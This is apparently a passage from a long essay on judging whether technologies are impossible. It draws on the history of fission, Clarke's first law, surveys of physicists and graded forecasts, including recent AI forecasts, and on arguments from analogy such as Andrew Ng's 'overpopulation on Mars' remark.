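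A sceptic who read the patent in 1935 would have been right to reject the beryllium reactor. The general idea of a chain reaction was much better, because it replaced a vague hope with a testable condition. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave the same condition in 1934 when asked whether nuclear energy was a fantasy. He said it would work if somebody found a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them.

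The condition also made the search finite. Szilard wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one, but the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann couldn't raise the money for him. Suppose a forecaster had given even odds that exactly one element would work or that none would, with each element equally likely to be the one. After 91 failures, the chance that the last element would work would have been 1 in 93. Uranium is element 92, so a search in order of atomic number would have reached it last.

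Szilard did not get that far. Indium, another element he had hoped would work, also failed, and in late December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later he cabled London asking that the request be ignored.

### The discovery of fission

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934. The experiments produced several new kinds of radioactivity, and the obvious explanation was that the group had made elements heavier than uranium. In September 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi had not ruled out most of the lighter elements, and suggested that the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She was right, but she did not test the idea and nobody else followed it up. Physicists had reason to find it far-fetched, since in four decades they had never seen a nucleus throw off anything bigger than a helium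 nucleus.

Others nearly discovered fission by accident. Fermi covered his uranium with a thin sheet to block its ordinary radiation, but according to the Nuclear Museum, the sheet also blocked the large fragments he would otherwise have detected. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer detected such fragments from thorium but assumed his Geiger counter was faulty.

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. They could hardly believe it. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the explanation. A neutron can make a uranium nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid until the electric repulsion between its two ends tears it apart. They calculated from the loss of mass that each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, and on 13 January 1939 Frisch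 detected the fast fragments.

At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible when he first heard of it. A few hours later he saw the electrical pulses from the fragments, changed his mind, and within minutes suggested that fission should also release neutrons.

Fission was not yet a source of power. The magazine Science News Letter pointed out in February that producing the neutron that split a nucleus still took more energy than the split released. Whether fission could become a source of power depended on whether Szilard's condition held.

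When a colleague suggested a chain reaction, Frisch doubted it, reasoning that the existence of uranium deposits meant there were too few neutrons to sustain one. Rutherford had reassured a friend in 1919 with a similar argument, that if atomic disintegration were feasible it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". But in 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had in fact worked as natural reactors about two billion years ago. Even if no natural reactor had existed, that would have been only weak evidence against a chain reaction, because engineers can purify and arrange materials in ways that rarely occur underground.

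Fermi, who had moved to New York, was also doubtful. By Szilard's account, his first answer was "Nuts!", and he then explained that there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at 10 per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if people may die of it. (People now retell this exchange in arguments about AI, as in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*.)

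Fermi's figure was probably too low even on the evidence he had. After absorbing a neutron, the uranium nucleus that splits has 144 neutrons. It can break into barium and krypton, whose heaviest stable forms have only 132 neutrons between them, so the fragments start with at least 12 too many. They can turn some of these into protons, but it was a fair guess that a few would fly off.

### Counting neutrons and separating isotopes

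In March and April 1939, teams in Paris and New York measured how many neutrons are released when a uranium nucleus splits. One result was about 2 and the other 3.5. The correct value is about 2.5, which means a chain reaction can lose 60 per cent of its neutrons and keep going.

The measurements should have quickly changed a doubter's estimate. Suppose each result was nine times as likely if fission released enough neutrons as if it did not. Starting from Fermi's 10 per cent, one experiment raises the probability of enough neutrons to 50 per cent, and a second independent one raises it to 90. It was still uncertain whether anyone could use those neutrons. That spring, the British physicist George Thomson gave a power source about an even chance and thought a bomb much less likely.

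Bohr had found a serious obstacle in February. Natural uranium is a mixture of two main isotopes, or forms of the element. He worked out that slow neutrons split only the rare one, uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of it. The common one, uranium-238, absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Separating the two is extremely hard because they are almost identical chemically and differ in weight by only about 1.3 per cent.

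On 16 April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb was out of the question, because "It would take the entire efforts of a country". His objection was about cost, and his estimate was fairly good, since the American project eventually spent two billion dollars. But the cost didn't make a bomb impossible for a country willing to make the effort. By the end of the month, Bohr said at a public meeting that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory.

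### The Frisch-Peierls estimate and the first reactor

Another doubt was whether an aeroplane could carry a bomb. In 1939 Szilard thought that a bomb would probably be too heavy and would have to go by ship. By early 1940 Frisch was in Birmingham, where his colleague Rudolf Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass without putting any numbers into it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235.

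In their March 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Peierls wrote that earlier arguments against a bomb had overlooked the possibility of making one from separated uranium-235. They put the critical radius at 2.1 cm, and a uranium ball of that size weighs about 0.7 kg. They expected the explosion to match 1,000 tons of dynamite and warned that the blast would probably cover the centre of a big city.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was about 70 times too low. A bare ball of uranium-235 has a critical mass of around 50 kg. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) identifies two wrong assumptions. They ignored how neutrons bounce off nuclei, and they used a chance of fission 20 times larger than the value known at the time. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still judges the analysis fundamentally sound, which is truer of the method than of the numbers.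 Their main conclusion survived because an aeroplane can carry 50 kg almost as easily as 1 kg. Exploratory engineering requires such a margin to be planned, but they had not planned it. If the true figure had been another 70 times higher, the bomb would have needed 3.5 tons of separated uranium.

Meanwhile Fermi worked on a chain reaction in natural uranium, which avoids the need to separate isotopes. Slow neutrons are so much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235 that they can make up for its rarity. Carbon slows neutrons down and, if it is very pure, absorbs few of them. Fermi's team built dozens of experimental stacks of uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, and on 2 December 1942 one in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, producing about half a watt. Nine years later, an American reactor generated enough electricity to light four bulbs.

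### What a forecaster could have believed

| Date | New evidence | Reasonable belief at the time | What only hindsight adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Protons release nuclear energy, but at a huge loss | No law forbids nuclear power, but it could take decades or never come | The neutron would solve the problem |
| 1934 | Szilard and Landau state what a chain reaction needs | There is a possible route, but nobody knows a suitable element | Fermi was already splitting uranium |
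| January 1939 | Uranium splits and releases 200 million electronvolts | A chain reaction is a serious possibility, depending on the neutrons | Each split releases about 2.5 |
| April 1939 | Two teams count 2 and 3.5 neutrons | A reactor has about an even chance; a bomb may be too costly or too heavy | A government would pay two billion dollars |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls estimate a critical mass below 1 kg | A bomb might be ready during the war | The estimate was far too low, but the conclusion held |
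| December 1942 | The first reactor runs | Chain reactions are possible; the open questions are engineering and cost | The first bomb was less than three years away |

Criticising Einstein's near-certainty or Millikan's "not even a remote likelihood" doesn't rely on hindsight, because both men could have known then that they were reasoning only from the processes they had heard of. But it is hindsight to say that Rutherford should have foreseen fission in 1933, or that physicists should have believed Noddack without an experiment.

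The table also applies only to a forecaster with inside knowledge. Szilard's patent was secret, American physicists stopped publishing fission results in 1940, and the public heard about the memorandum and the reactor only after the war. Someone who relied on published papers in 1944 would have found little progress after 1940 and might have concluded that the research had failed.

The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had made a better forecast in 1922, when he wrote that people might control atomic energy in the near future or only after a century. He had no grounds for adding that it would "inevitably happen", but the range was sensible. A missing mechanism may be discovered within a few years or never, so a forecaster should not declare the technology impossible, and should spread the probability over a very wide range of dates and leave some probability that it never arrives.

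In 1933 nobody could have told from the amount of energy stored in nuclei which way of releasing it would work first. Before 1914, people hoped to release it by making radioactive elements decay faster, but more than a century later nobody can speed up the decay of radium on demand. Fission was discovered only five years after Szilard's idea. Rutherford and two colleagues fused heavy hydrogen nuclei in 1934, but an American laboratory didn't get more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it until 2022, and the lasers had drawn far more than that from the grid.

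The rule covers only technologies that have passed the check against physical law. Radium showed that nuclei could release energy at a net gain, so people were looking for another way to do something nature already did. Supporters of the EmDrive also lacked a mechanism, but any mechanism would have had to violate the conservation of momentum, so a forecaster has no reason to give it the same benefit of the doubt.

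## How much weight an expert's "impossible" deserves

Most people who hear that a technology is impossible can't check the physics themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the expert who says it. The best-known advice, from Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), is to expect the expert to be wrong. Clarke supported it with a collection of famous mistakes, which can't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

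### Clarke's first law

Clarke sorts mistaken verdicts into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't see or won't accept where they lead. Clarke's examples include Newcomb on aeroplanes and Bickerton and Campbell on Moon rockets. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke's two main examples are Rutherford on atomic power and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn what the heavenly bodies are made of. About 25 years later, scientists were finding out with the spectroscope, which identifies elements by their light.

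Clarke based his first law on such cases. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is possible is "almost certainly right", and one who says that it is impossible is "very probably wrong". He joked that "elderly" means over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics.

Clarke's two labels, failure of nerve and failure of imagination, are hard to apply in advance. He writes in one chapter that Newcomb lacked the courage to face the facts of aeronautics, and in another that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, which is ignorance rather than a failure of nerve. Failures of imagination are no easier to spot, since Clarke says that nobody can anticipate the breakthroughs that cause them. The mere possibility of a breakthrough would count equally against every verdict of "impossible", including the verdict on perpetual motion, which Clarke accepts.

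Clarke's evidence is stories about well-known people. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, dismissed the idea of dividing electric current among many household lamps. Edison, who proved him wrong, later opposed alternating current. Clarke had campaigned for spaceflight and admits that he enjoys saying "I told you so". He doesn't report how many verdicts of "impossible" he examined, or how many turned out to be right.

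### What lists of failures leave out

Suppose experts judge 1,000 proposals, 900 of which are impossible. They reject 95 per cent of the impossible ones and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the possible ones. That makes 855 correct verdicts of "impossible" and 20 wrong ones, so the verdict is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Experts could be this reliable and still make enough mistakes to fill a chapter like Clarke's.

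Now suppose that somebody has already removed the proposals that break a known law, and that only 100 of the remaining 1,000 are impossible. The same experts correctly call 95 of those 100 impossible, but they also wrongly call 180 of the 900 possible ones impossible. A verdict of "impossible" is now wrong 65 per cent of the time, much as Clarke's law predicts.

The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, in both cases, so the expert's verdict should multiply the odds of impossibility by 4.75 in each, but the starting odds differ greatly. Nobody has measured these rates for real experts, but the example shows why a forecaster should check a proposal against physical law before asking what experts think of it.

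Correct rejections are easy to forget because they don't make good anecdotes. The Paris Academy received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle, and its members were right to doubt every one. Lists of failures also mix different kinds of claim. Clarke's list includes Cherwell, whose physics was correct, and Bush, whose forecast was mainly about timing.

Some of the quotations are also false. Many lists quote the physicist Lord Kelvin as saying that "heavier than air flying machines are impossible", but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* marks this as a misquotation with no known source. Kelvin did write a letter on 8 December 1896 to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who flew in man-carrying kites. According to the University of Houston's *Baden Baden-Powell*, Baden-Powell was trying to rebuild the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin declined to join, writing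 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from any of the trials he had heard of.

Kelvin's letter was a bad forecast, written seven months after Langley's steam-driven model had flown over the Potomac. But he named no law, gave no calculation and didn't use the word "impossible". He did use the word in 1851, when he wrote that no machine can move heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. This is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, which still holds.

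Kelvin was in his twenties when he wrote the 1851 paper and 72 when he wrote the letter, so Clarke could cite both in support of his law. A forecaster in 1896 had a better reason than Kelvin's age to treat them differently, because the paper stated a principle that anyone could test and the letter expressed a lack of faith.

### Murphy's survey of physicists

In 2012 Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, heard a student say that anything people can imagine can be done. In response, he surveyed professors at several leading American physics departments, along with graduate students and undergraduates, about 20 futuristic technologies. He describes the survey in Do the Math's *Futuristic Physicists?*. Respondents could rate each technology as likely within 50, 500 or 5,000 years; likely eventually; unlikely ever; or less than 1 per cent likely or impossible. The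 table gives some of the professors' answers.

| Technology | Median answer | Share answering "unlikely ever" or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars in wide use | within 50 years | 4% |
| Fusion power | within 500 years | 8% |
| Robots that converse and do housework | within 500 years | 10% |
| Permanent Moon colony | within 5,000 years | 18% |
| Flying cars as the main transport | unlikely ever | 60% |
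| Teleporting people | under 1% or impossible | 85% |
| Faster-than-light travel | under 1% or impossible | 92% |
| Travel through wormholes | under 1% or impossible | 96% |

Pessimism grew with seniority. By Murphy's count, the undergraduates dismissed three of the 20 ideas, the graduate students seven and the professors eleven. A gloomier outlook among older people may explain part of this pattern but not all of it, since hardly any professors doubted that fusion power would come, and undergraduates were warier than professors about robots.

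The survey collected opinions without testing them, so it doesn't show what is possible or when anything will arrive. Murphy doesn't report how many people answered, and he concedes that the questions mix physical possibility with practicality. Flying cars already exist, so the 60 per cent must have been thinking mostly of cost, safety and traffic. Centauri Dreams' *Physicists Surveying the Future* (2012) adds that few of the professors are likely to have been fusion engineers. The median professor would not commit to robots arriving within 50 years, yet about a decade later language models could hold an intelligent conversation, although robots that do housework are taking longer.

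Murphy makes a serious argument for trusting physicists more now than in Kelvin's day. Two hundred years ago, physics still had gaps at everyday sizes and energies. The remaining gaps are at distances below about 10⁻¹⁸ metres and at the scale of the whole universe, so a new law is unlikely to make an otherwise impossible machine of ordinary size work. Clarke, by contrast, took several of his examples from the decades after 1895, when physics was changing unusually fast.

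There is good reason to believe a physicist who calls a technology impossible because a known law forbids it, but much less reason to believe one who calls it impossible only because nobody knows how to build it. Aeroplanes and Moon rockets needed no new laws of physics, and people can still find new materials and processes within known laws.

### When enthusiasts call hard things near

Experts are too optimistic about new technologies at least as often as they wrongly call them impossible, and researchers have measured the excess optimism better. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of experts grade the list. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and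 communications correct, but a much smaller share in every other field.

Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight judges graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better. About 45 per cent passed. Satellite broadcasts to homes did well, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

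Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. It isn't certain that they meant this as a probability, but Muehlhauser has a good argument that they did. They described a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows odds of up to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought the hundred forecasts on their main list were more likely than that.

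The economist John Kay (1998) suggests in *The future is not what it used to be* that the error arose from projecting the recent pace of change. Anyone who did this in 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicine than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Some of what failed to appear, such as automated grocery shops, was feasible but unwanted.

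The 45 per cent is a score for timing, because a grade of 3, meaning "not yet", counted as a miss. Human hibernation, for example, may still be achieved.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports a similar exercise on three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke himself. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for successful forecasts. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases.

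| Writer | All predictions: right / wrong | About technical capability only | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 (44%) | 11 / 4 (73%) | 10 / 11 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 (47%) | 85 / 82 (51%) | 14 / 10 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 (32%) | 14 / 20 (41%) | 1 / 16 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. In 1949 Clarke, already elderly by his own definition, wrote that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983. These scores also mostly measure timing, and many of the predictions had no date, so Arb filled in the writer's average. Karnofsky considers the results respectable for casual guesses, which seems fair for Asimov and Clarke. But about half the technologies they expected by a certain date missed it.

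Scores of this kind depend heavily on the scorer. One admirer credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy, citing a list of his predictions. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the same list and put the figure at 7 per cent. Luu gave 3 per cent to Kaku, who attaches time spans to his classes of impossibility.

An enthusiast can be right about the principle of a technology and still expect it too soon. In the 1820s Charles Babbage understood how a machine could carry out long calculations automatically. He received £17,000 from the British government but never finished one, which Clarke blames on the machine tools of the time. Even a forecast corrected for optimism may be too early. Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, thought in 1968 that the film *2001* was too hopeful in sending a crew to Jupiter by 2001, and guessed 2025 instead.

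### Forecasts about AI

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

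The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd was more hopeful than most, but still put the chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He also expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

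Todd says he erred partly because he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Most other forecasters faced the same uncertainty, so their misses are closer to one shared mistake than to dozens of independent ones. If progress had slowed, many of them would have looked too optimistic at the same time.

Optimists have also been wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by August and counted four as missed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its sample is no more representative than Clarke's. The two records are compatible, because a prediction can miss a one-year deadline and still come true soon afterwards.

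All of this is evidence about F(T), the chance that a possible technology arrives by a given year, and hardly bears on p, the chance that AGI is possible at all. Researchers who expected a mathematical breakthrough in 2054 were badly wrong about the date, but they never said it was impossible.

### Questions to ask about a verdict

The weight an expert's "impossible" deserves depends first on whether the obstacle lies in the expert's own field. Newcomb, Campbell and Woolley were astronomers, and a knowledge of astronomy isn't enough to judge how light an engine can be. In Murphy's survey, the professors' view of wormholes deserves more weight than their view of flying cars, because flying cars depend on traffic and money as well as physics.

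Credentials alone should add less weight to an expert's "impossible" than one might expect. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so the study doesn't suggest that sceptics are especially unreliable. Luu, by contrast, found that accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply, but picked those forecasters from memory because they had done well. Wise's evidence on expertise is better, though both studies looked at predictions of what would happen, not of what physics allows.

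The reasons behind a verdict therefore matter more than who gives it. If the expert names a law, other people can check whether it applies, but they must also check what else the argument assumes. Clarke imagines telling a physicist in 1890 that two pieces of uranium-235 will explode when brought together. The physicist would reply that energy has to come from somewhere, and would rule out chemical reactions, batteries, springs and flywheels. He would be right about the law but wrong about the explosion, because his list of energy sources would leave out nuclear fission, which was unknown in 1890.

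It also helps to know whether the expert has studied the proponents' calculations. Clarke complains that Campbell could have avoided his error by consulting Goddard's paper, which had been in print for two decades. But a critic can read the proponents' work and still be wrong, as Woolley was when he reviewed a book on rockets for Nature in 1936 and dismissed its plans as "essentially impracticable". A critic's verdict deserves more weight when they can point to the step that fails, as Tajmar's team did when they traced the EmDrive's apparent thrust to a warped fastening.

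Finally, a forecaster should check whether the expert has given similar verdicts before. Woolley called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, after German V-2s had reached space and a year before the first satellite. According to Clarke, Newcomb conceded after the Wrights flew that flying machines might just be possible, but denied that one could carry a passenger as well as a pilot. The Wrights carried a passenger in 1908. A single failed verdict is weak evidence about a person's judgement, but repeating it in a slightly different form after it has failed is much stronger evidence.

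Additional experts add little evidence if they all rely on the same argument. With the likelihood ratio of 4.75 from the earlier example, three independent verdicts of "impossible" would multiply the odds by about 107. Three people repeating Bickerton's figure for nitroglycerine would multiply them by only 4.75.

Enthusiasts should face the same questions. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people could in effect stay ahead of old age. He estimated that the gain was already almost half a year per year, but Luu puts the actual American figure at about 0.2. By 2016, 15 years after the prediction, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

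## When an analogy is a reason to dismiss a technology

Some critics call a technology impossible by comparing it to something absurd rather than by citing a physical law it would break. Enthusiasts argue the reverse, that because people were wrong to call flight impossible, the new technology will come too. Both arguments are very weak until someone identifies the feature that made the absurd thing impossible, or flight possible, and shows that the new technology has it.

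### Naming the shared feature

In an argument from analogy, we note that two things are alike in some known ways and infer that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The philosopher Paul Bartha writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for when this works. The obvious rule, which counts each similarity for the conclusion and each difference against it, would lend support to absurd arguments. For example, "has the same colour as", for swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", for lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

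In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The known similarities must be causally connected, in Y, with the feature that the argument carries over to X, and X must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Bartha thinks requiring a causal connection is too strict, because it would rule out sensible guesses like one Benjamin Franklin made in 1749. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. He guessed that pointed metal rods would also attract lightning, as they attract laboratory electricity, and he proposed an experiment to check. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one. Bartha therefore requires a clear connection of some kind in Y, and no known difference that would break it in X.

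*Analogies and Missing Premises* (Govier, 1989) examines a step that arguments from analogy usually leave out. Someone who argues that B is W because A is W and both have features x, y and z seems to assume that "it is in virtue of x,y,z that A is W". When a critic dismisses a proposed technology because it resembles an impossible one, the missing step is that a certain feature makes the impossible one impossible. Once the critic has stated this step, anyone can check whether the proposed technology has that feature, without relying on the comparison.

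Some analogies are good reasons to dismiss a technology. The EmDrive is like a car whose driver tries to move it by sitting inside and pushing on the windscreen. The car goes nowhere because the driver also pushes backwards on the seat, and nothing leaves the car. Nothing leaves the EmDrive's cavity either, so conservation of momentum rules out thrust for the same reason.

### How little a resemblance proves

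Suppose that people can find a striking comparison with something absurd for 90 per cent of impossible ideas and 80 per cent of distant ones. Hearing such a comparison then favours impossibility by a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Someone who thought an idea had a 50 per cent chance of being impossible should raise that to 1.125/2.125, or about 53 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take 19 independent comparisons like this.

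Comparisons with a verified shared feature are much rarer, and therefore much more informative. If critics could find one for half of all impossible ideas and, by mistake, for 2 per cent of distant ones, finding one would be 25 times as likely for an impossible idea as for a distant one. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that an idea was impossible should then raise that estimate to 96 per cent.

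The figure of 80 per cent for distant ideas may even be too low. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018) argues that hunting for resemblances always produces a plausible case, and gives some deliberately silly examples. One is that superstar physicists draw resources away from the rest of the university, so naturally they imagine stars that suck in everything around them. That is no evidence against black holes. Another is that fusion power stations would work like stars, so stars are the "real" fusion power stations and nobody will ever build one. Alexander was replying to the writer Ted Chiang, who had compared the superintelligent AI that technologists fear to capitalism. (Several readers objected that Chiang was mainly criticising capitalism.)

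The opposite argument, that X will arrive because critics also called successful technologies impossible, is no stronger. Almost every ambitious technology has had critics who called it impossible, whether or not it was. If 95 per cent of distant technologies and 99 per cent of impossible ones have such critics, learning that X has them gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 in favour of impossibility, so it can't be a reason to expect X to arrive.

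### Newcomb's comparison with squaring the circle

In his 1903 article, Newcomb recalled that mathematicians had tried since antiquity to square the circle, double the cube and trisect the angle, and had finally shown that they could not. He asked whether engineers might have to admit the same about flight. According to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he added, "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion". He was less cautious in the 1906 reprint in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, where he called it "quite clear" that success required a great discovery rather than a great invention.

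Testing the comparison requires knowing why nobody can square the circle. Starting from a line of length 1, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths obtainable by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. A square with the same area as a circle of radius 1 needs a side of √π, and Lindemann proved that this is not one of those lengths.

The proof depends on the rules, which allow only two tools and demand an exact answer. The problem can be solved if either rule is dropped. The ancient Greeks squared the circle using special curves, and anyone willing to use 355/113 for π can construct an almost exact square. For a circle with a radius of one kilometre, the square's side would be wrong by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

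Unlike squaring the circle, building an aeroplane doesn't require exactness, and inventors can use any tool. Newcomb did limit his claim to known substances, machinery and forces, which is a little like limiting a geometer to ruler and compass. But the geometer's tools are fixed by definition, while engines were getting lighter every few years. Newcomb also had no equivalent of Lindemann's proof that the circle can't be squared with those tools, because the square-cube argument he meant to serve as one left out speed.

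Newcomb made a better comparison in 1901, when he discussed an expedition that Congress had sent to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. He compared this with using dynamite to raise the tide in New York Harbor whenever a large ship had to sail, and he named the feature the two share. Rain on dry land requires a huge mass of moist air from somewhere else, just as a high tide requires a huge mass of water, and an explosion brings neither. A centimetre of rain on one square kilometre weighs 10,000 tonnes. The comparison doesn't cover a cloud that is already overhead and nearly ready to rain or snow. In 1946 an American researcher made snow fall from such a cloud by dropping dry ice into it.

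Newcomb also compared airships with steamships, and this time the comparison favoured airships. The analogy works because both float, so doubling every dimension of either multiplies its carrying capacity by eight but its resistance at a given speed by only four. He concluded that a very large airship, at least 200 feet across and 800 to 1,000 feet long, might outrun the fastest Atlantic liner. In 1936 the German airship Hindenburg, 804 feet long, was crossing the Atlantic in two or three days, while the fastest liners took about four.

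Newcomb also rejected the opposite argument, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He wrote that this was a bad inference about "a wonder long sought and never found". Someone in 1800 trying to imagine the century's inventions would probably have named the flying machine, but not the railway or the telephone. He took this to mean that inventors don't solve the obvious, long-studied problems. This is a reasonable warning against easy optimism, but he didn't count any cases, and he mixed problems that a proof had ruled out with ones that were merely hard. Alchemists had tried for centuries to turn one element into another, and Rutherford did it less than twenty years after Newcomb wrote.

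### Woolley on space travel

P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, used an analogy to support space travel in his 1936 book *Rockets through Space*, reminding readers that people had thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. In his review for Nature, *Interplanetary Travel* (1936), Woolley replied that such an analogy "may be misleading, and we believe it to be so in this case". Clarke mocks this reply in his chapter on failures of nerve, since spacecraft had reached the Moon by the time he wrote it.

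But Woolley was right about the analogy. An aeroplane pushes against the air and burns oxygen from it, whereas a rocket in space must carry everything it needs. The Wrights' success was therefore hardly any evidence that rockets would work in space. Goddard's calculations were much better evidence, and Cleator could have relied on them without mentioning aeroplanes.

Woolley also gave physical reasons for his view. He repeated Bickerton's point that no chemical fuel can lift its own mass away from the Earth, though he saw that a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. He thought the main problem was that sending 20 tons to Venus and back would take a 20-million-ton rocket. He asked how a small party with ten tons of equipment could put up a two-million-ton rocket on Venus for the journey home. He also doubted that a parachute could survive the heat of re-entry.

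These were serious objections to landing a crew on Venus and bringing it back, which nobody has done. They don't apply to a probe that flies past Venus and never returns. Such a probe has to leave the Earth at about 11.5 km per second. With an exhaust speed of 2.5 km per second, the ideal mass ratio is about 100 instead of a million. An American probe flew past Venus in 1962. The Apollo planners avoided Woolley's problem of the return rocket by keeping the ship for the journey home in orbit round the Moon.

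His conclusion was also milder than its reputation. He called the scheme "essentially unpractical" (Clarke's often-repeated version has "impracticable") and rejected interplanetary travel "under present conditions". He even suggested sending a rocket up a hundred miles to record the Sun's ultraviolet light, which the atmosphere blocks. American scientists first recorded some of that light with a captured V-2 ten years later.

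Woolley's "utter bilge" remark of 1956 was instead about money. In the longer quotation that Watson gives in *Reaching for the Stars*, Woolley immediately added that nobody would ever put up enough money, and that astronomers would learn more by spending the same amount on telescopes and other equipment. Dworetsky, in a 2004 letter to Times Higher Education, adds that Woolley said a trip to the Moon would cost as much as a major war, and that he knew about the plans to launch small satellites. Woolley's estimate of the cost was quite good, but he was wrong to think that no government would pay it. The Apollo programme cost about 25 billion dollars, and the Korean War had cost the United States about 30 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

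The Spectator's columnist Pharos (1956) was delighted by the remark and wished that Woolley had told the enthusiasts to take up model yachting, which Pharos thought a prettier pastime than dreaming of Mars "with a goldfish-bowl over one's head". A space helmet's resemblance to a goldfish bowl has no bearing on whether anyone could get to Mars.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the longer version in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of unfriendly AI, he allowed that hostile AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but concluded that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". People often quote the analogy as if he had called hostile AI impossible.

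Calling hostile AI impossible means giving it no chance of ever arriving, while calling it distant only means that it is unlikely to arrive soon. Whether to work on it now also depends on what the work would achieve. Some effort today can be worthwhile even if the danger is centuries away, as with the burial of nuclear waste, and a danger can be close without anyone having a useful idea of what to do about it.

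Ng's comparison can't rest on observation, because Mars has never been overpopulated. It is what Govier calls an a priori analogy, which uses a real or invented case to argue that people should treat similar cases alike. Work on Martian overpopulation would be wasted partly because the people who eventually face the problem will have plenty of warning. A colony of 1,000 people growing by 2 per cent a year would take about 700 years to reach a billion. It would also be wasted because nobody can study the problem before there is a colony.

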